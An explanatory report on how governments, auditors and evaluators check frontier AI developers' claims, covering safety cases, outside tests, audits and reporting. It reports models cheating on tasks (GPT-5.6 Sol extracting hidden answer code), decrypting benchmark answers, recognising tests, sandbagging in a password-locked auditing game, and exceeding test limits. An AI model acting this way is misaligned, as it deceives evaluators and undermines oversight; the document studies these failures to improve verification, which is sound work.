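# Checking claims about advanced AI and sharing information about its risks among governments and developers

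## What claims are made about advanced AI, and why are they hard to check from outside?

The companies that build advanced AI systems know more about them than anyone else. They make claims about what a new system can do, how it behaves and how well they have protected it. Governments, customers and competitors must decide how far to rely on those claims. Verification means using evidence to establish whether a specific claim is true. A related problem is getting information about a danger from the company that discovers it to the people who could act on it.

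Most of the concern is about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. Developers, the companies that build these models, train them by adjusting a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, and the leading developers mostly keep theirs secret. They also use models inside the company before release, or without ever releasing them, which is known as internal deployment.

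Two publications from the late summer of 2026 show how much outsiders' ability to check a claim can vary. On 8 September OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the result and came with the proof both in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can download the Lean version and run the check, so accepting the result doesn't require trusting OpenAI.

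About three and a half weeks earlier, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published a long self-assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report concluded, among other things, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, was low. Outsiders cannot download anything that would confirm this. The same is true of any company's statement that a model is safe enough to release, and of much of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also wrote that the model behind the proof was far more capable than its best public one, that strict safeguards stayed in place throughout, and that nobody had looked at the private work of two mathematicians who were using its products on related problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* rightly notes that anyone can check the mathematics, but no outsider can inspect the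 training process to find out where the ideas came from.

Even a proof checked in Lean can take work to verify from outside. Lean establishes that the proof is valid, but not that the theorem in the code is the one in the headline. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, includes a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never promised that it would. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the blog's author did not have enough memory to compile it and had to use a machine lent by Anthropic. Because the code is public, a doubter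 with enough patience and hardware can still check these results, whereas someone who doubts the Risk Report does not have the materials to start.

### Where the difficulty comes from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to compare those principles with the organisations' conduct. It proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. The typical promises it lists range from fairly checkable, such as a company following its stated rules on data, to practically impossible to check, such as a company acting in line with society's interests.

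The paper made ten recommendations. Some were institutional, such as outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Others concerned software, such as logs that let an investigator reconstruct what happened, or hardware, such as chips with security features and precise measurement of computing power. Checking was hard, according to the paper, because the systems were complex, many parties were involved, the field moved quickly and, perhaps most of all, claims were too vague to assess with the little that companies made public.

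Outsiders now struggle to check claims about advanced AI more because they lack access than because the claims are vague. Much of Anthropic's 186-page report, for example, is precise. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers must keep some safety details confidential, and note that companies already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats because a full account could help an attacker. They expect non-public information to become more important, because companies may run their most dangerous systems only internally, and capable models may deceive their testers or do badly on purpose. Developers also have a commercial interest in the results of their own assessments, and their safety staff work under pressure to meet release dates.

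### Five kinds of claim

Claims about capability concern what a model can do. It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. A single proof of a famous theorem, for example, is better evidence of mathematical ability than any test score. Developers support claims that a model cannot do something with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A model may fail an evaluation because the testers were poor at elicitation, which means using tools, prompting, further training and effort to bring out a model's full ability. Even a good test samples only a small part of what people might ask, which limits the statistics. If the model is unreleased, outsiders cannot test it at all.

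How a model tends to behave is a separate question from what it can do, since a model might be able to mislead its users but never do so. A claim that it never will covers every situation it might encounter, including those no tester thought of. Such claims are also hard to check because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better in tests than in use. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

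A third group of claims concerns safeguards and security: filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of what the model does, and protection of the weights against theft. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with automated filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on Anthropic's Risk Report, says that until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A tester probing the public product could not have seen the gap, because it was on a different route into the models. Anthropic did not spot the problem during those eleven months either, as a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August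 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes. A company can therefore make a false claim about its safeguards without being dishonest, so an outside check is worth having even for a company one trusts.

Other claims concern what a company does internally, such as which unreleased models its staff use and for what, who approves a launch, and how much of the research its models now carry out. The best outside look at that last question so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and the risks they pose. Its team spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team saw data on staffing, training and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly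 twice the earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

This kind of access can change the conclusions of an assessment. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public still has to trust both Anthropic and METR on a good deal, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

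The last kind of claim concerns compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). OpenAI put the Navier–Stokes effort at about 130 billion output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes), out of 300 billion for all the problems it tried. For the October results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported average compute equal to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. An outsider can neither count those tokens nor easily convert them into operations. It is even harder to check what the compute was used for, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one, and a total does not distinguish the two.

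### Taking one claim apart

Real safety claims usually mix several of these kinds. Consider the sentence "this model gives no significant help in making weapons". Safety engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries have a method for such sentences, which the 2020 paper recommended for AI. They split the top claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and spell out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Anything that someone asserts without justification counts as an assumption. Applied to the weapons sentence, the method gives something like this:

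| Component claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The version that testers examined is the version in use, on every route by which people reach it, and later updates have not changed the result. | Records that tie each result to particular weights and settings; a full list of the routes; new tests after each change. |
| The tests cover the weapons and the people that matter. | A written analysis by weapons specialists of who might try to build what, and where they would get stuck. |
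| "Significant" has a fixed meaning. | A threshold chosen before testing; a trial that compares people who have the model with people who have only books, search engines and older models. |
| The model lacks the ability. | Tests with the safeguards off and skilled elicitation; some reason to think that the model did not underperform on purpose. |
| Safeguards stop users from drawing on the ability. | Long, determined attacks by outside experts; logs showing that the filters ran on all traffic. |
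| Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. | An inspection of the company's security, including attempted break-ins. |

The developer does not need all six. The quality of the filters hardly matters for this claim if the model lacks the ability, but if the model has it, the claim depends entirely on the filters and the security of the weights. A developer can therefore publish the same sentence about successive models for completely different reasons, and a reader who sees only the sentence will not notice the change.

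An outsider should also be less confident in the whole claim than in any one of its components. Suppose the developer relies on safeguards, which leaves five components that must all hold, and an outsider is 95% sure of each. If the five are independent, the outsider should be only about 77% sure that all of them hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), which is low for a claim about mass-casualty weapons.

Anthropic similarly divides its public case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, so that a critic can say exactly which step looks weak. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. No test could establish that, so about the best anyone can do is show the list of threats to people outside the company and see whether they find anything missing.

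### Who does the checking

Three terms for this work are easy to confuse: evaluation, verification and audit. An evaluation tests a model, for example by giving it 200 chemistry problems and scoring the answers. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much compute it used. An audit, which can include both, is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which sorts audits into four levels of assurance, argues that the auditor must look at the whole organisation, because a company can have poor security even if its model passes every test. Some outside reviews are more limited. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version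 of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important Western developers include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These six share safety and security information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In the United States, AI testing for the government is done by CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), the AI testing and standards centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the United Kingdom, the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, often before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

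### Sharing, reporting and response

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to an authority that a particular event has occurred, usually required by a law or an agreement. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mainly by the affected company's own staff.

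In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. The Forum, whose members are the companies that would have to report, also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that leave time for analysis. If telling a competitor about a weakness can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will tell competitors less. A law that requires companies to send in reports does not create an office able to act on them.

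The first serious American attempt to compel disclosure does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the federal government about the training of their most powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that the duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. Developers had to report even if no accident had happened. The order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

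Receiving a company's red-team results also doesn't verify them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recalls helping to set up the federal testing effort at NIST under that order. Taylor says a consortium of more than 200 organisations worked well, but the small evaluation team lacked the money and access to work inside the frontier companies. Taylor now runs a firm that sells AI with checkable results and so has an interest in the subject, but the admission reflects poorly on Taylor's own record. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The testing centre continued under new names, but developers no longer had to report large training runs.

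## What can an outside test of a model show?

An outside test is an evaluation carried out by someone other than the developer, usually a government institute or a research organisation such as METR. It can help check claims about a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, but claims about a company's own conduct need an audit. People commission a test to learn about a danger, but the test produces a score. Inferring the danger from the score takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong.

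### From a threat to a score

In June, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test illustrates these steps well because METR was open about the step it had trouble with.

A tester starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause which harm and how. METR was mainly concerned with loss of control, particularly whether Sol could carry out AI research without people. A tester worried about biological weapons would need quite different tasks.

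The tester then chooses tasks to stand in for the threat. METR used software tasks and sorted them by how long each would take a person. It then used the model's successes and failures to estimate a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring before running any tests. It also recommends keeping questions or answers private, since a model trained on them will score too high.

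The developer decides what access to give testers. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied instructions for setting up the model's tools and answered a questionnaire.

If testers refine their elicitation method (their prompts, tools and settings) on the same questions they use for the final score, they will fit the method to those questions and the score will be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result.

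METR had trouble scoring Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

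The last step is to infer risk from the score. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That argument is reasonable, but the other results came from OpenAI, which developed the model. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

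### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, the test shows that it has that ability. A failure doesn't rule the ability out, because someone with better tools, better prompts or more computing power may get the same model to succeed a week later.

A model's success on a test shows the ability being tested only if the model did the task as intended. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Doing so demonstrates an ability, but not the one the test was meant to measure.

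The most common reason for a misleading failure may be that the tester stopped too early. For *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI ran models at a range of token budgets. No model completed a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved around 8% of the institute's shorter hacking tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. The institute also estimated time horizons on these shorter tasks at an 80% chance of success, a stricter standard than METR's. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

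A fixed computing budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a limit that was adequate last year may hide more of a model's ability this year. Extra computing power doesn't help everywhere. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem to be largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

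OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) says that testers should choose their set-up to fit the claim they want to support. To find out what a model can do, they should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user might reasonably have. To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack, including any special software that an attacker would build. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, testers should report the result as a lower bound.

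The playbook also asks testers to run OpenAI's models at least once through Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in Codex, but there is good evidence that a developer's own tools can make a very large difference to a model's test results.

### Two evaluators, two scores

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. A team at Princeton tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the standard software it used for every model and reported a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and got 78%.

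*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports the Princeton team's check of Carlini's work. The automatic grader had marked correct answers wrong on eight tasks, and a ninth task was impossible because a dataset had disappeared from the web. With those errors fixed, the score was 95%, more than double what it had been about a week earlier with the same model. The grading errors had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the team built the benchmark, too low for the errors to stand out.

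Claude Code isn't the best choice for every Claude model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the Princeton software. The team isn't sure why, but suspects that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. If so, testing models with the same tools makes them simpler to compare but may put one of them at a disadvantage.

The same model often scores differently on the same test when the setup changes. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found that changing only the software around the model moved scores on a popular coding test by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The choice of host can also affect scores for open-weight models, which many companies host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, which a grader marks as wrong. A second evaluator can repeat a test only if the first has recorded the exact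 model version, host, code and settings, and has kept the full logs. NAAIMES recommends doing all of this.

Evaluators can also disagree because they chose different tasks. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek had reported scores similar to those of American models about two months old, but CAISI found the model level with one eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark, so a faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions were not public.

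CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. But CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. Its limit of a million weighted tokens on its main coding and hacking tests also looks low beside the UK institute's budgets, so the absolute scores may be too low. The comparison between models is more reliable, since every model had the same limit.

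### What more access adds

A tester with only the public interface sees what an ordinary customer sees. This access works well for testing safeguards but poorly for measuring ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

Testing a version without safeguards solves this problem. It also shows roughly what an attacker could do with the model after getting past its filters. When CAISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with closed American models at exploiting software flaws, it tested the American ones with their system-level safeguards off. Such tests carry risks, so the testing environment has to be secure too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had seen models act beyond the intended limits of a test.

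Access to a model's reasoning can change how testers interpret a result. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. Apollo led the model to understand that a high score might cause its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control runs. It may have answered honestly because it recognised the test, a possibility that testers could not have identified from the answers alone.

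Written reasoning is incomplete because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. It could also become less informative if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good. METR credited OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training.

Testers who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity or train it themselves. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. A developer could let outsiders train a closed model on the developer's own servers without handing over the weights. Training helps a great deal in catching models that hide what they can do.

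### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be too low to show up in 1,000 runs.

If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

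(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

For 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous events is 0.3%. At ten million runs a day, there could be up to 30,000 dangerous events daily within that bound. To lower the bound to one event a day, the tester would need 30 million clean runs. A single failure among the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

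The calculation depends on the runs being independent. If the tester used 50 prompts 20 times each, and the model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way, the test is closer to 50 trials than 1,000, and the bound is then about 6%.

It also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is harder to ensure. If 1% of real use is of a kind the tester never tried, such as very long sessions or an uncommon language, the clean runs put no limit on the failure rate there. At ten million runs a day, the test would provide no direct evidence about 100,000 of them. Attackers make the problem worse because they deliberately search for the rare inputs that fail.

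One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

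The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked it directly. They also assume, but did not test, that the model answers honestly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that found internal signs that a model recognized a test on about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

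Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and findings on this conflict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent runs into a warning or a restriction partway through a long task. All six behaved worse in the tests, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when tested. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted results substantially in opposite directions.

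In *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, simply stating that the prompt was a test of the model's behaviour greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on their answers, for almost every model in that experiment. The blogger peralice found a similar effect on cheating in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), after adding one line about a benchmark of agent behaviour to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Earlier findings are also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study that found little effect in open-weight models, and others in which awareness made models refuse more or act covertly less.

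When a model recognises that it is being tested, the size and even the direction of the effect on its behaviour depend on the model and on what it takes the test to be about. No standard correction will therefore turn a test score into a prediction about real use. Evaluators could measure the effect for each model by running the same tasks with and without the cues that give a test away, but developers don't always publish such measurements. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

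*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining is more useful to the public than issuing a clean result that the evaluator doesn't believe.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether evaluators would notice, researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

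The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that these two models still had the ability, the researchers required each to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models performed normally, but some had odd habits, such as using many double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion.

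The blue team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

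After training on a single correct worked example from the test, every model that had been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) showed its full ability. Some models that had not been sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. But evaluators who only want to know what a model can do don't need to know whether it was holding back. They can train every model this way before measuring it, and the researchers recommend that developers do so for now.

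This remedy warrants caution. Passwords may be easier to undo than underperformance a model has worked out for itself. The experiment used tasks with clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. It covered only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. The remedy also requires the ability to train the model. An outsider with only the public interface can only read transcripts and try prompts, the methods that worked worst for the blue team.

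### How long a result lasts

A common objection to this testing is that the results go out of date almost at once, and the evidence for this is strong. By May 2026 the newest models were succeeding nearly every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's suite of short hacking tests, even with a small budget, so the suite could no longer measure how good they were. Forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that by 2028 models might manage tasks of more than 7 minutes without writing out any reasoning, and by the end of the decade tasks of about 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model, released within months of the forecast, at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

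But the objection mostly counts against using an old test as reassurance. If a model really did something dangerous in a test, those weights can still do it for as long as anyone holds a copy. A failure to do it becomes weaker evidence whenever someone builds better tools or the price of tokens falls, even if the developer never changes the model, as happened with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The objection is therefore a good reason to retest released models but a poor reason to skip testing.

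Repeated testing also reveals trends that a single test can't. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same two simulated attacks. Performance rose with the computing budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Comparisons like this work only if the test conditions stay the same. When METR changed its task suite and software, it retested models under the new set-up.

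Once models can complete every task in a test suite, testers learn little from running it again and need longer, harder tasks. These are expensive to run. UK AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. The institute is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

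## How do independent auditors check a company's account of its own safety?

A test covers only the model the developer hands over. It can't show that the company is running a stronger model internally, or that managers approved a launch before the safety team finished its work. To find that out, an auditor has to go into the company, read its records and question its staff.

Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. Besides verifying a company's claims, auditors would judge it against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. If they only verified claims, a company could pass by promising very little. Several of the plan's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more of this work.

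### What an audit would cover

The plan covers four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal; theft of a model or of users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would look at the company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor who checked only one of these could miss a problem. For example, a thorough test of Anthropic's public product would have found its biological filters working, despite the gap in them.

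Audits cover internal deployment because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. Auditors would therefore interview staff and see non-public material, including model internals, training processes, governance records and the company's allocation of compute. They can compare these sources. If a company lists five models but its compute records show a large training run that produced none of them, the auditor can ask about that run. Meeting minutes can show whether executives saw a worrying result before or after they approved a launch.

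Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence on the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them. Each finding would therefore state the conditions it depends on, and would lapse when any of them is no longer met. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that change constantly, such as the settings of a public model.

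### Four levels of assurance

The less an auditor has to take on trust, the more confidence the audit deserves. The plan grades audits on this basis, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The grade applies to the audit, not the company, so an AAL-2 audit could well find that a company is dangerous.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
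| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

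Only an AAL-4 audit rules out serious deception, and no audit reaches that level yet, so every current audit assumes some good faith from the company. At AAL-1, a company could probably hide an unreleased model by leaving it out of the documents it gives the auditor. This would be harder at AAL-2, where the auditor sees more records, but still possible.

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have audits at AAL-1 or above, and the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. The AAL-1 baseline is modest, since it mostly requires companies to catch up with the best existing practice. Even so, it would be a big change for the field, because most outside assessments at the time used only public information and products. Developers that did grant more access typically did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and they could influence the assessment's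 timing and scope and what the assessor published.

An auditor's confidence depends on time as well as access. An auditor with a few weeks and a set of documents can check whether an argument is coherent, but it takes much longer to see how a company behaves when a release date is close.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are probably the best example of what outsiders can do now. They date back at least to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

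METR has not always accepted Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though METR did not show that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR (2026) had handled an earlier review, of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, in much the same way. Readers can therefore see how a review changed as the company revised its text.

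The October 2026 review concerned misalignment. In its August report, Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company also thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. If a model was misaligned only in certain contexts, Anthropic argued, its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

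Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An outside reviewer has good reason to put more weight on capability, since much of the evidence about it doesn't come from the developer. A progress report by METR (2026) says that the evidence for its wider assessment earlier in the year included public information about how AI performs in the real world and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also considered the absence of signs that AI agents had some dramatic ability,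 since one would expect to see such signs if they did. By contrast, evidence about Anthropic's training and monitoring comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

Limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve. According to the same progress report, agents could already recreate some complex programs that would take a person weeks, without seeing the source code. If the safeguards haven't improved by the time limited capability no longer provides reassurance, a reviewer with the same evidence would have to reach a different conclusion about the risk.

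It is harder to argue that a company would have noticed severe misalignment. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. It says that each makes severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the evidence this way is reasonable if the four lines would fail for different reasons.

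Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of severe misalignment is 20% before any checks, and that each of two checks would catch it two times out of three, with no false alarms. If the checks fail independently and both come back clean, the chance falls to about 3%. But a model that hides its aims well enough to pass one check may pass the other for the same reason. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 8%, the same as after one clean check. An auditor should therefore ask what the checks have in common as well as how many there are.

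The internal report also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is strong evidence that reviewers need non-public material, though the public still has to rely on METR's account of what the examples show.

The October review was more limited than a full audit, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not have found a problem that Anthropic had failed to notice or write down. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

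METR had much better access for its November review of the section on automated research, because the review was part of its 11-week assessment of the company. The review probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers can then tell when evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters.

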